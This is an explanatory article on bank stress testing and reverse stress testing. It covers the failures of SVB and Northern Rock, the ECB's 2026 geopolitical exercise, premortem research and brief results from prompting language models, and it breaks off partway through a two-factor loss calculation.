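Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the trade-press article *SVB failure signals Fed's need for a speed rethink*. The bank put much of the new money into bonds. When interest rates rose by more than four percentage points from March 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. SVB announced a restructuring on 8 March 2023, suffered a run the next day and failed on 10 March.

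The Federal Reserve's main stress test scenarios for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were deep recessions in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero. A bank with a lot of long-dated bonds usually does well in such a scenario, so these scenarios did not test how much it would lose if rates rose sharply.

But SVB never took those tests. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure shows that the bank had to run its own annual tests from 2014 to 2018. Congress then loosened the rules for banks of its size, which ended the requirement. SVB came back within the rules as it grew, but because of a long transition period, its first test by the Federal Reserve would have been in 2024, instead of 2020 under the old rules.

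The review suggests that the old rules might have helped, partly because they would have required SVB to write scenarios about its own weaknesses. That is plausible, but the Federal Reserve's recession scenarios would probably have missed the problem. SVB's capital ratio would also have understated it, because SVB could leave out paper losses on bonds that it might sell. Counting those losses would have reduced its CET1 ratio at the end of 2022 only from 12.1% to 10.4%. Bonds that a bank says it will hold until they mature stay at cost in either calculation. A capital test would have caught SVB only if it had assumed higher interest rates and counted the losses on all of SVB's bonds.

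SVB did have warnings from its own tests. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (2023) describes what the bank did with them:

- The interest-rate limit that the board set used one scenario, a gradual fall of 100 basis points over a year. It measured only the effect on short-term income.
- Staff also estimated how a rise of 100 basis points would affect the bank's long-term value. The result was outside the bank's limits for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022. In April 2022 staff changed the model to assume that depositors would stay longer, which improved the result without removing any risk.
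- In the same year the bank sold hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because managers were more worried about falling ones.
- A test of whether the bank could meet withdrawals for 30 days showed a shortfall of about $18 billion at the end of August 2022. In October managers changed two assumptions, which cut the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion.

A rise of 100 basis points was enough to show SVB's managers the danger, though it was far milder than what happened. They disliked the result and changed the assumptions, much as Haldane's account of incentives would predict, and this was a bigger problem than a lack of severity.

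The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, so its emphasis deserves some caution. Its Inspector General also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the effect of rising rates on SVB's bonds, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had neglected basic financial risks and needed to refocus on them, and that tougher rules alone wouldn't fix this. The Federal Reserve has since widened its range of scenarios. The 2024 results covered several new ones, according to Patomak Global Partners' *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*.

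### Did any test of the whole system give a warning?

Borio and colleagues looked at tests of whole banking systems, which central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had run in many countries before the crisis. They knew of none that had identified the growing danger. On 19 August 2008 the IMF wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October.

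Borio and colleagues argue that this was more than bad luck. Most stress-testing models assume that a crisis starts with a big outside shock, such as a deep recession, which then damages the banks. Real crises often start with banks lending too much during a boom. An ordinary setback then brings some of them down, and a recession follows. Just before the crisis, profits are high, few borrowers are defaulting and property prices make loans look safe. A tester who feeds those figures into a model needs an enormous shock to produce any failures, and few people take such a shock seriously during a boom.

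Borio and colleagues show how a severe scenario can still be too mild. Before 2007, banks often tested bonds backed by pools of mortgages as if they were company bonds with the same credit rating. The researchers repeated this test with the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, which date from the Great Depression, and assumed that prices would fall by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Actual prices still fell further for all but the top-rated bonds, because company bonds were the wrong comparison for mortgage-backed ones.

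In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) tested whether scenarios based on past data would have been severe enough for 43 banking crises in 30 countries. Only just over half of these crises followed weak or unstable economic conditions. For each crisis, they built a simple growth forecast using only the data available beforehand. They then applied the worst surprise in that country's record a year before the crisis and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

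| Crises | Number | Test milder than reality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| After three years of high growth | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of low growth | 14 | 36% |
| Started in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |

The forecasts used only past growth, so a model with more variables might have done somewhat better. But the statistical patterns behind the forecasts broke down near the time of 28 of the 43 crises, and adding variables would add more patterns that could break down.

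Borio and colleagues themselves reply that a stress test can be useful without predicting anything. Once a crisis has begun, testers can see which loans are going bad, so they know what to stress. Banks' figures are already poor, so a smaller shock exposes the weak banks, and managers are more willing to believe the results. A test can then show how much capital banks need, as SCAP did in 2009, or separate the banks worth saving from those with no future, which was closer to the aim in Japan in 2004. Alfaro and Drehmann's results support this, since their simple scenarios were severe enough in 64% of the crises that followed low growth.

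Tests in calm years have some value too, because they make banks collect data and get economists, lenders and supervisors to discuss the same events. But acting on a warning can do damage if it comes only once the crisis has started. Frame and colleagues point out that if OFHEO had discovered the shortfall as the housing market turned, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might have had to cut back their mortgage business, which could have made the crash worse.

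### Ways to set the severity

The simplest scenario to choose is a repeat of the worst event in the available record. It is easy to defend because nobody can call it impossible, but it assumes that the next crisis will be no worse than any in the record. This approach fails when the record is short or calm, as it did for British banks in 2007, and it fails most often after several good years.

A longer record would have given British banks a recession of 3.8%, much closer to what happened than 1.4%. Haldane's share prices go back to around 1700, when, as Alfaro and Drehmann point out, the United States was still a colony. The usual objection, that the economy has changed too much for such old data to be relevant, is fair when estimating a precise probability but weaker when using an old disaster as a minimum level of severity. The more serious limit is that a new product has no long record.

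A fixed shock, such as a rise of 200 basis points in interest rates every year, makes results easy to compare over time. However, it can be far too small for current conditions, and the people who choose it may pick the wrong direction, as SVB's board did. Adjusting the shock to current rates can also weaken the test. The 1992 law for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac called for a rise of at least 600 basis points in the ten-year interest rate but capped the new rate at 175% of its recent average, which made the test milder when rates were low and had the most room to rise. Starting from 8%, the rate could rise by the full 600 basis points, to 14%, but starting from 4%, it could rise by only 300, to 7%.

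Another option is to make the shock larger in good times. Borio and colleagues suggest raising the severity when credit and property prices are far above their long-run trends, which has often happened a few years before a crisis. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios usually take unemployment to about 10%, so the rise is larger when unemployment starts low. This approach counters the false comfort of a boom, but the indicators give only a general sense that risk is growing, and testers still have to work out where. People also tire of warnings when a boom lasts for years, and they are least willing to accept a harsher test at that point, when they most need it.

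Finally, experts can invent a scenario. Only this method can include something with no precedent, but other people may refuse to believe it. Before August 2007, the gap between two key interest rates for lending between banks was normally 10 to 15 basis points. In the crisis it passed 300. Alfaro and Drehmann doubt that anyone would have accepted a scenario with a gap that large before the crisis. Experts can also share the mood of the time, and before 2007 most thought that complex mortgage products made banks safer. Alfaro and Drehmann suggest starting with new products that are growing quickly and businesses that are unusually profitable. A bank that had tripled in size in two years would have been an obvious place to look.

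Plausibility matters much less if the aim is to find the point at which a bank would fail. The invented bank could keep increasing the 40% fall in property prices in its scenario until its CET1 ratio reached 7%. If that took a 90% fall, its staff should suspect that the model is wrong before they conclude that the bank is safe.

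## Running a reverse stress test: from failure back to causes

Raising the fall in property prices until the CET1 ratio reaches 7% is the quickest reverse stress test a bank can run. It measures how much of a known danger the bank could survive, but every scenario it produces is a larger version of one the bank already had. To find causes that nobody has listed, the testers have to start from the things the firm can't do without. The work has seven steps:

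1. State the failure endpoint precisely enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened.
2. List what the firm depends on to avoid it, such as lenders, customers, suppliers, computer systems and legal permissions.
3. Look for events that would remove those dependencies, especially events that would remove several at once.
4. Write each route to failure as a dated sequence.
5. Check the sequence against the firm's own figures.
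6. Judge how plausible it is.
7. Change something, then run the sequence again.

### Stating the failure

The UK rule's endpoint is a loss of market confidence that stops a bank from doing business. The PRA's *SS31/15* (2015), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives two examples: most of the firms that trade with the bank refuse to continue, or its shareholders refuse to put in new capital. The PRA may also ask the bank to name the level of financial resources at which it thinks its plan would fail. These endpoints describe harm to the firm, so they don't suit a failure that mainly hurts other people.

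A bank can reach this point with plenty of capital left. Its mortgages may be worth more than everything it owes, yet it may not have the cash to repay a loan when it falls due. Its lenders also have little reason to wait and see. Suppose a fund lends a bank £100 million for a month at half a percentage point a year more than it could earn elsewhere, which brings in about £42,000 extra. If the fund sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half the loan, its expected loss is £50,000, so it does better to lend elsewhere. Hamilton (2010), describing the original rule, adds that trading partners may try to end contracts they have already signed.

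Northern Rock failed in this way. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) shows that the bank's assets rose from £17.4 billion in 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, while its deposits from the public rose only from £10.4 billion to £24 billion. Most of the rest of its funding came from professional investors, partly as short-term loans that the bank had to keep renewing and partly through bonds backed by its mortgages. The mortgages looked sound, and almost none were subprime.

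On 9 August 2007 the markets for short-term lending froze. Northern Rock told the FSA about its problem four days later, and the authorities spent a month trying to solve it in private. Savers queued outside the bank's branches only after it announced, on 14 September, that it would get an emergency loan from the Bank of England. They withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). On 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee their deposits.

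The bank's funding before and after the run shows that professional lenders took out even more than savers did:

| £ billion | June 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits from the public | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Short- and medium-term loans from investors | 26.7 | 11.5 |
| Mortgage-backed bonds | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Covered bonds (long-term, also secured on mortgages) | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Loan from the Bank of England | 0 | 28.5 |

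The first two groups withdrew about £29 billion between them, and the Bank of England's loan replaced nearly all of it.

The *Fifth Report* of Parliament's Treasury Committee blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too much on wholesale funding (money from professional investors). Shin argues that the mortgage-backed bonds, which many accounts single out, were mostly too long-term for investors to pull out quickly. The bonds did contribute in one way, because the bank had planned to sell about £5 billion of new ones in September and couldn't.

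A reverse stress test that defined failure as a capital shortfall would probably have missed the danger. In July 2007 Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30% because it expected to have spare capital for several years. The bank may have been weaker than it looked, since Property Week, citing *The Times*, reported that it had breached its capital rules about six months before it collapsed. But it hadn't told its shareholders about the breach, so the breach is unlikely to be why lenders withdrew in August.

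Northern Rock had tested its funding as well. A former director told MPs that the board had approved 20 scenarios, 15 of which involved a shortage of cash. Then all of the bank's funding markets closed together and stayed closed, which matched none of the scenarios. Its managers had thought that borrowing from many kinds of investors made the bank safe. In a reverse stress test, they would have started from the day the bank couldn't repay its lenders, and the most direct cause of that is all the lenders refusing to lend at once.

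### From dependencies to a dated sequence

The invented bank's first reverse stress test ended in a shortage of capital, so its staff now try one that ends in a shortage of cash. The endpoint is that, within the next year, the bank can't make a payment on the day it is due, even though its CET1 ratio is still above 10%. Because the ratio has to stay above 10%, the staff must look for causes that don't depend on large loan losses.

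They list everything the bank needs to make payments on an ordinary day. Beside each item they write who could take it away, how quickly and why. Two items stand out. Professional lenders provide £12 billion, of which £3 billion comes up for renewal every week. Depositors hold £60 billion, of which £15 billion is above the deposit insurance limit. The bank has £3.5 billion of cash and £12.5 billion of government bonds to meet withdrawals.

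These two sources of money are nominally separate, but both groups would leave if they began to doubt the bank's property loans. The staff therefore need an event that would cause that doubt. The PRA suggests that firms consider the failure of a major trading partner or of another large firm in the market, and the staff choose the failure of a rival that lends to the same kind of landlords.

| Day | What happens | Cash and bonds left (£bn) |
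|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rival reports a large loss on property loans | 16 |
| 4 | The rival closes, and newspapers list other banks with similar loans | 16 |
| 8–12 | Lenders refuse to renew £3 billion and depositors withdraw £4 billion | 9 |
| 15–19 | Lenders refuse to renew another £3 billion and depositors withdraw £5 billion | 1 |
| 22 | Another £3 billion starts to fall due and the bank can't pay it | |

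Interest rates haven't moved, so the bank sells its bonds for about what it paid, and its CET1 ratio is still about 12% when it fails.

Dates and amounts make the story possible to check, unlike a phrase such as "confidence drains away". The department that manages the bank's cash can look up what falls due each week. It finds that the first draft wrongly counted £4 billion of the bonds, which the bank can't sell because it has already pledged them as security for other borrowing. The bank therefore starts with £12 billion and has £5 billion left on day 12. It needs £8 billion the following week, so it fails several days earlier than in the first draft.

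The staff can judge plausibility one link at a time. In the scenario, depositors withdraw £9 billion, or 15% of all deposits, in two weeks. Northern Rock's savers withdrew about 19% of theirs in a few days, although they had more reason to run because deposit insurance at the time covered only the first £2,000 in full. The £9 billion is also 60% of the invented bank's uninsured deposits, so uninsured depositors, who have the most to lose, could account for all of it. These checks show that no link is absurd, but they don't give the yearly probability of the whole chain. Banks with suitable data can instead use a model to calculate the most probable route to failure. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) proposes this approach for company loans.

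When a test reveals an unacceptable risk of failure, the PRA expects the firm to devise realistic measures that take into account how much time it would have to react, and to consider changing its business plan. The invented bank has less than two weeks between the rival's closure and its own. It could hardly issue shares or sell a business that quickly, so the useful changes are those it makes beforehand.

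One option is to replace half of the £12 billion with one-year loans. If these cost half a percentage point more, the bank pays an extra £30 million a year. When the staff rerun the sequence, lenders withdraw £1.5 billion a week instead of £3 billion. The bank still runs out of money in the third week, at the end instead of partway through, which is a poor return for the extra £30 million.

The bank could also arrange in advance to borrow £10 billion from the central bank, with mortgages as security. It could then repay the last £3 billion it owed to short-term lenders and the last £6 billion of uninsured deposits, and have £1 billion left. The staff would still have to ask how insured depositors would react to news of the loan, since news of a similar loan started the queues at Northern Rock.

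The staff then look for another route to the same endpoint, because the PRA rule requires firms to identify a range of adverse circumstances. It also requires them to update the test more than once a year if markets or the economy change substantially.

### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had 110 of them run a reverse stress test in 2026. Each bank had to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). It then had to describe how the same events would affect its cash and operations, and which management actions it would take. The test replaced one the banks would otherwise have had to submit that year.

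The ECB based the 300-basis-point target on history. When EU banking sectors lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB called its target "conservative but not excessively severe", and about a fifth of the banks chose a higher figure.

The margin over history is smaller than it looks. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) notes that governments, central banks and the banks' own actions often limited the historical losses. The historical figures also cover whole national banking sectors, so some individual banks must have done worse. In the 2026 exercise, banks had to reach 300 basis points before counting any management actions. They couldn't assume any government support that hadn't already been approved, though they could assume that central banks would change interest rates.

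The ECB banned new support because it thinks a prudent bank shouldn't plan on being rescued. The ban also stops banks from assuming a government guarantee, which would let them survive almost any scenario on paper and teach their staff nothing about what would have happened without it.

A fall of 300 basis points is serious, but it would leave most banks far from failure. Euro area banks had a combined CET1 ratio of about 16% at the end of 2024, so an average bank that lost 300 basis points would still have about 13%. In the 2025 test, which used an ordinary severe recession, the combined ratio fell to 12% and only four of the 96 banks missed their capital or leverage requirements. The ECB warns against comparing the falls in the two exercises, because the 2025 test used stricter common rules, but the levels still show that the 2026 exercise didn't push a typical bank to failure.

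A fixed fall is also more serious for some banks than for others. Losing 300 basis points would barely affect a bank that starts at 25%, but it might force one that starts at 11% to stop paying dividends. Hurlin and colleagues describe an alternative endpoint, the regulatory minimum of 4.5% plus any required buffers. An average bank would then have to explain a fall of up to 11.5 percentage points, which would be harder and probably more revealing.

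Their paper also shows how easy it is to misstate an endpoint. The ECB's target was a fall of three percentage points, but Hurlin and colleagues' formula multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97. For a bank starting at 16%, the formula gives a fall of only 48 basis points, to 15.5%, when the target was 13%.

### What the banks came up with

The banks chose many different triggers, including wars, sanctions, trade disputes, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or tension around Taiwan. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to its own business, even if another was more likely, and it considered the variety a success.

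The variety of the scenarios doesn't show that they are right, however. The ECB could check whether a bank's scenario made sense and matched its loans, but nobody has checked the scenarios against real events. We therefore don't know whether the closure of a strait would cost a particular bank 300 basis points rather than 100 or 600.

To reach the same target, some banks also had to assume a much deeper recession or a much larger fall in property prices, relative to past experience, than others did. Suppose one bank reaches the target when the economy shrinks by 4% and another only when it shrinks by 15%. The second bank may be safer, perhaps because it lends less against each property. Or its model may hardly respond to a recession, in which case the bank would also underestimate its losses in a milder one.

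A supervisor can't tell from the target alone which explanation is right, but could run a past recession through the second bank's model and check whether it reproduces the bank's actual losses. Comparing the bank with others that hold similar loans would also help. The ECB found some models that were plainly wrong, including cases in which loan losses fell when they should have risen. Some banks also assumed that they would keep expanding during the crisis, and so counted income that they might never earn.

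Many banks linked capital and cash only weakly in their projections. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. The median projected ratio fell only from 186% to 163% over a year in which each bank lost at least 300 basis points of capital. Several banks projected almost no pressure on their cash.

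That might be right for a bank with loyal, insured depositors, but it is hard to believe of many banks in the same crisis. News of losses can drive lenders away and force sales that reduce capital further, as in the invented bank's first reverse stress test. The design of the exercise may have contributed to the problem, because it set the banks a target for capital but none for cash. A bank could therefore complete the main task without asking whether its lenders would stay. The ECB (2026) said in July that it would follow up with the banks concerned.

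Banks named cyberattacks more often than any other operational problem. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed them and 57 put them first. Failures at outside suppliers came next, with 44 banks. These numbers show what banks worry about but give little information about the possible damage, because the 300 basis points did not have to include operational losses. Several of the 24 banks that didn't list cyberattacks included an attack on power or other infrastructure elsewhere in their scenarios and counted the cost as loan losses.

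### When many banks plan the same response

The banks also reported what they would do to limit the damage. For the banks that put figures on their plans, these management actions would recover a substantial part of the lost capital. Many of them planned the same things:

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
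| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Change interest rates on loans or deposits | 39% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

The ECB found most of these plans reasonable for one bank acting alone, but some may work less well in a crisis that hits all the banks. If 44 banks (40 per cent of the 110) each tried to sell €1 billion of loans, €44 billion would come onto the market at once, and many of the usual buyers would be other banks in the same trouble. Prices would fall further than any one bank had planned for, as they did when the invented bank's rivals sold bonds alongside it, and some sales might not happen at all.

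Dividend cuts are more reliable, because a bank keeps the money whatever its rivals do. They may also be less embarrassing when every bank makes them. But investors who have lost dividends across the whole industry are unlikely to welcome requests for new capital, which 22% of the banks were counting on raising. The ECB also found that some banks planned large payout cuts without understanding well how investors would react.

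Cutting new lending could do the most harm if half of the banks did it together. Each bank would reduce its own risk, but companies that needed to refinance their loans would find no lender. Some would default, like the landlord in the invented bank's property slump, and the recession would become deeper than in the banks' scenarios.

As with Lloyd's and its syndicates, only the ECB could see this problem, because it had all 110 answers. It could tell the banks that 40% of them plan to sell assets and have them rerun their scenarios with lower prices. This would be a version of the repeated rounds Haldane proposed. It would avoid part of Borio and colleagues' objection because the banks have already reported what they would do, though they might have misreported it.

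The PRA expects firms to estimate the effect of a scenario first without any management actions and then with them. The second estimate should include only actions that the firm "could, and would" take in the scenario's market conditions. For an asset sale, that means naming the likely buyers and explaining why they would still have money to spend.

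## Does assuming failure help people find its causes?

Assuming that a firm has failed stops people from dismissing the scenario as too unlikely. It may also help them think of causes. Experiments give some support to "prospective hindsight", the idea that people come up with more causes for an event when they imagine that it has already happened. But related experiments show that people overlook causes missing from a list and find detailed stories too convincing.

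### The 30% claim

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He was citing a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, and managers and consultants often repeat the figure. But *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons without assessing their quality. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who were told it might happen. A team that would have listed ten causes of a bank's failure might list 13, but the experiment doesn't show that any of the extra three would be right.

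Imagining that a bank has already failed puts the failure in the past and removes any doubt that it happens. Mitchell and colleagues varied timing and certainty separately. Moving the event from the future to the past made little difference, but certainty made explanations longer, with more specific events and fewer general conditions. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose, rather than just making them spend more time on the task.

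In a reverse stress test, telling staff "the bank will fail next March; explain how" should therefore work about as well as telling them "it is next April and the bank has failed". Phrases such as "in the unlikely event that" probably do more harm than using the future tense. The preference for particular events also helps, because staff have to write a dated sequence that others can check.

### The premortem

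Klein, a psychologist, turned the idea into a meeting called a premortem. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

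In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem gave the team permission to talk about a failure they could already imagine. That permission may be its main benefit at a bank where staff fear for their bonuses.

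Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) reported an early trial in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to *The premortem*, 178 students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar effect among 53 students assessing a plan for changing passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

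Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither result shows that the students found the real weaknesses. In the 2010 trial, confidence rose again after the students suggested solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. That would be reasonable if the solutions were good, but some, like the invented bank's longer-term loans, achieve very little.

Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports a trial that comes closer to testing whether people find the right causes. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to suggest changes. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Experts then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced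 them.

*The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures. The plan was based on a real project, so the experts could also check whether teams had spotted the serious problems that its original managers had missed, and the premortem teams did better on this too. This second result is the most relevant to reverse stress testing, but the 101 participants formed only 17 to 25 teams. The comparison also can't show which part of the premortem helped. If members of the premortem teams first wrote down their ideas individually, as Klein recommends, that might explain some of the gain.

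Asking people for the worst case may work almost as well as a premortem, which asks them to assume the plan has failed. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure. In another, 82 people evaluated an unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more. The methods also produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a firm with time for two sessions could use both.

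### What people do with the reasons

Premortems can produce long lists of possible problems without changing a project much. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams at the start of year-long projects. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. One common reason was that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs.

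Assuming failure may also lead people to blame the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made people less confident, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results.

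Luck decides many basketball games, so some of this blame was fair. These people were judging their own performance, whereas a bank's staff are judging a plan that many people made. But a bank could easily make the same mistake by blaming its failure on a war or a rival's collapse, since neither reflects badly on anyone in the room. To prevent this, staff can write down two causes for each step, the outside event and the decision that left the firm exposed to it. In the invented bank's cash failure, the event was the rival's closure and the decision was to borrow £12 billion that lenders could withdraw within a month.

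Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz had students list either three or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing in a coming exam. The effect on confidence depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Listing 12 ways to fail had much the same effect as listing three ways to succeed, because students who struggled to complete the longer list took the difficulty as a sign that failure was unlikely. Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason could have the same effect. A firm still needs the full list, but it shouldn't treat running out of reasons as evidence that it is safe.

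### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, used one for a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the main branches removed.

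Anyone who noticed that a shortened tree was missing causes should have added those causes' share of failures to "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. For one of the shortened trees, the correct figure was about 47%, but people put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose by only about half as much as it should have.

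Managers made the same mistake in a later experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*. The researchers removed six of the 12 causes from one branch of a tree and showed the rest to managers in the hospitality industry. The managers assigned very little of the missing causes' probability to "all other". Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main problem was that people judge likelihood from the causes that come to mind, and a list strongly influences which ones do.

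Every reverse stress test should have a branch for other causes, but these experiments show that the branch alone isn't enough, because all of the trees had one. Somebody also has to look for causes to put in it, and one way is to check how often the firm, or others like it, ran into trouble for reasons that no earlier test had included, as Northern Rock did. A bank that finds several such cases can't reasonably assign only 5% to "other causes".

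Two teams that work separately can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose the first finds ten routes to failure, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all routes, its eight routes imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

The teams have found 14 different routes between them, so about six are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that every route is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Colleagues at a bank usually don't think independently, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It is best to treat six as a minimum and to put some outsiders on the second team.

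The teams should also write their own lists before they see anyone else's, including the regulator's. The invented bank's staff chose the failure of a rival after the PRA had suggested it. That was sensible, but their test therefore shows little about what they would have found alone.

How a list is divided affects people's judgement. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. If a bank divides cyberattacks into five types but leaves "loss of funding" as a single line, the split may lead its board to worry too much about cyberattacks.

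### Detailed stories seem too likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in the coming year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average answer was 2.2%. A second group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%, even though any such flood would also count in the first question. Professional forecasters made the same error. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason.

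People judge long chains of events especially badly. In a 1969 experiment, Slovic found that people strongly preferred a gamble that required four likely events to one that required a single, less likely event, even though both gave the same chance of winning. Four independent events with an 80% chance each have only a 41% chance of all happening (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

This creates a problem for reverse stress tests, because the dates and amounts that let people check a story also make it more persuasive. Suppose the invented bank's staff think there is a 4% chance that a similar rival will close next year. If it does, they put the chance that lenders will refuse to renew their loans to the bank at 50%, and if lenders refuse, the chance that depositors will withdraw £9 billion at 50%. The probability of all three events is then 4% × 50% × 50% = 1%, but someone who reads the finished story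 with its day-by-day table could easily guess 3%.

The usual advice is to have people who didn't write the story judge its probability, and researchers have proposed the same separation for AI risk analysis. This keeps the writers' pride in their work out of the estimate, but stories also misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, who hadn't written them. To limit the story's influence, the judges could first estimate the chance that the bank runs out of cash for any reason. They could then receive the story's steps as a plain list and estimate the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

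If people put the chain of events at 3% and the failure as a whole at 2%, at least one figure is wrong, and it may be the 2%. The chain may have reminded them of a way the failure could happen that they had forgotten, in which case they should raise their estimate for the failure as a whole. People can easily overestimate the scenario in front of them and underestimate the failure as a whole, because they forget the causes that nobody wrote down.

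Writing several scenarios for each endpoint helps with both errors, because it makes any one story seem less inevitable and shows that the probability of failure has to cover many routes. However, people mostly take an alternative into account when they find it easy to imagine, so a bank that writes one scenario in ten pages and three more in a sentence each gains little from the other three.

### Experiments with AI models

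Language models can write failure scenarios in seconds, so they could supplement human teams. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a related idea by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write plans for 100 tasks. A "counterfactual foresight" prompt added structured checks for possible failures before the model wrote each plan. Plans written with this prompt averaged 1.48 fewer failures per task than plans written with an ordinary one. Latent failures, whose effects appear only later, fell by 0.58 per task. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18, although the true reduction could be close to zero.

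Results from forecasting are less encouraging. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts for getting language models to predict events. A prompt that combined hypothetical scenarios with a premortem changed the accuracy score by only 0.004, which could easily be chance. None of the other prompts reliably helped either.

The two experiments used different tasks, and newer models may forecast better, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the research on people, in which thinking about failure helps more with finding causes than with judging how likely they are. After a firm's teams have listed ways it could fail, the firm could ask a model to do the same and check each of the model's suggestions against its own figures. It would need better evidence before relying on the same prompt to estimate probabilities.

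## Calculating the most plausible route to a given loss

The invented bank's staff found their routes to failure by thinking and arguing. A bank can also calculate a route if it has a model that turns economic shocks into losses and an estimate of how likely different shocks are. It looks for the combination of shocks with the highest probability density among those that produce at least the target loss. The calculation uses density because any exact combination, such as one that includes a rise of 2.3174 points in unemployment, has a probability of practically zero. A higher density means that outcomes near that combination occur more often.

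A persuasive story can't influence this search, but the search covers only the shocks in the model. The scenario's estimated probability is also much less reliable than the scenario itself, as an example with two shocks will show.

### Two shocks and a loss of 300 basis points

Suppose a very simple model of the bank has two factors. The first, u, is the unexpected rise in unemployment over the next year, and the second, r, is the unexpected rise in interest rates. Both are in standard deviations, so u = 1 is a surprise of about the usual size. Each unit of u reduces the CET1 ratio by 60 basis points and each unit of r reduces it by 40:

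loss = 60u + 40r

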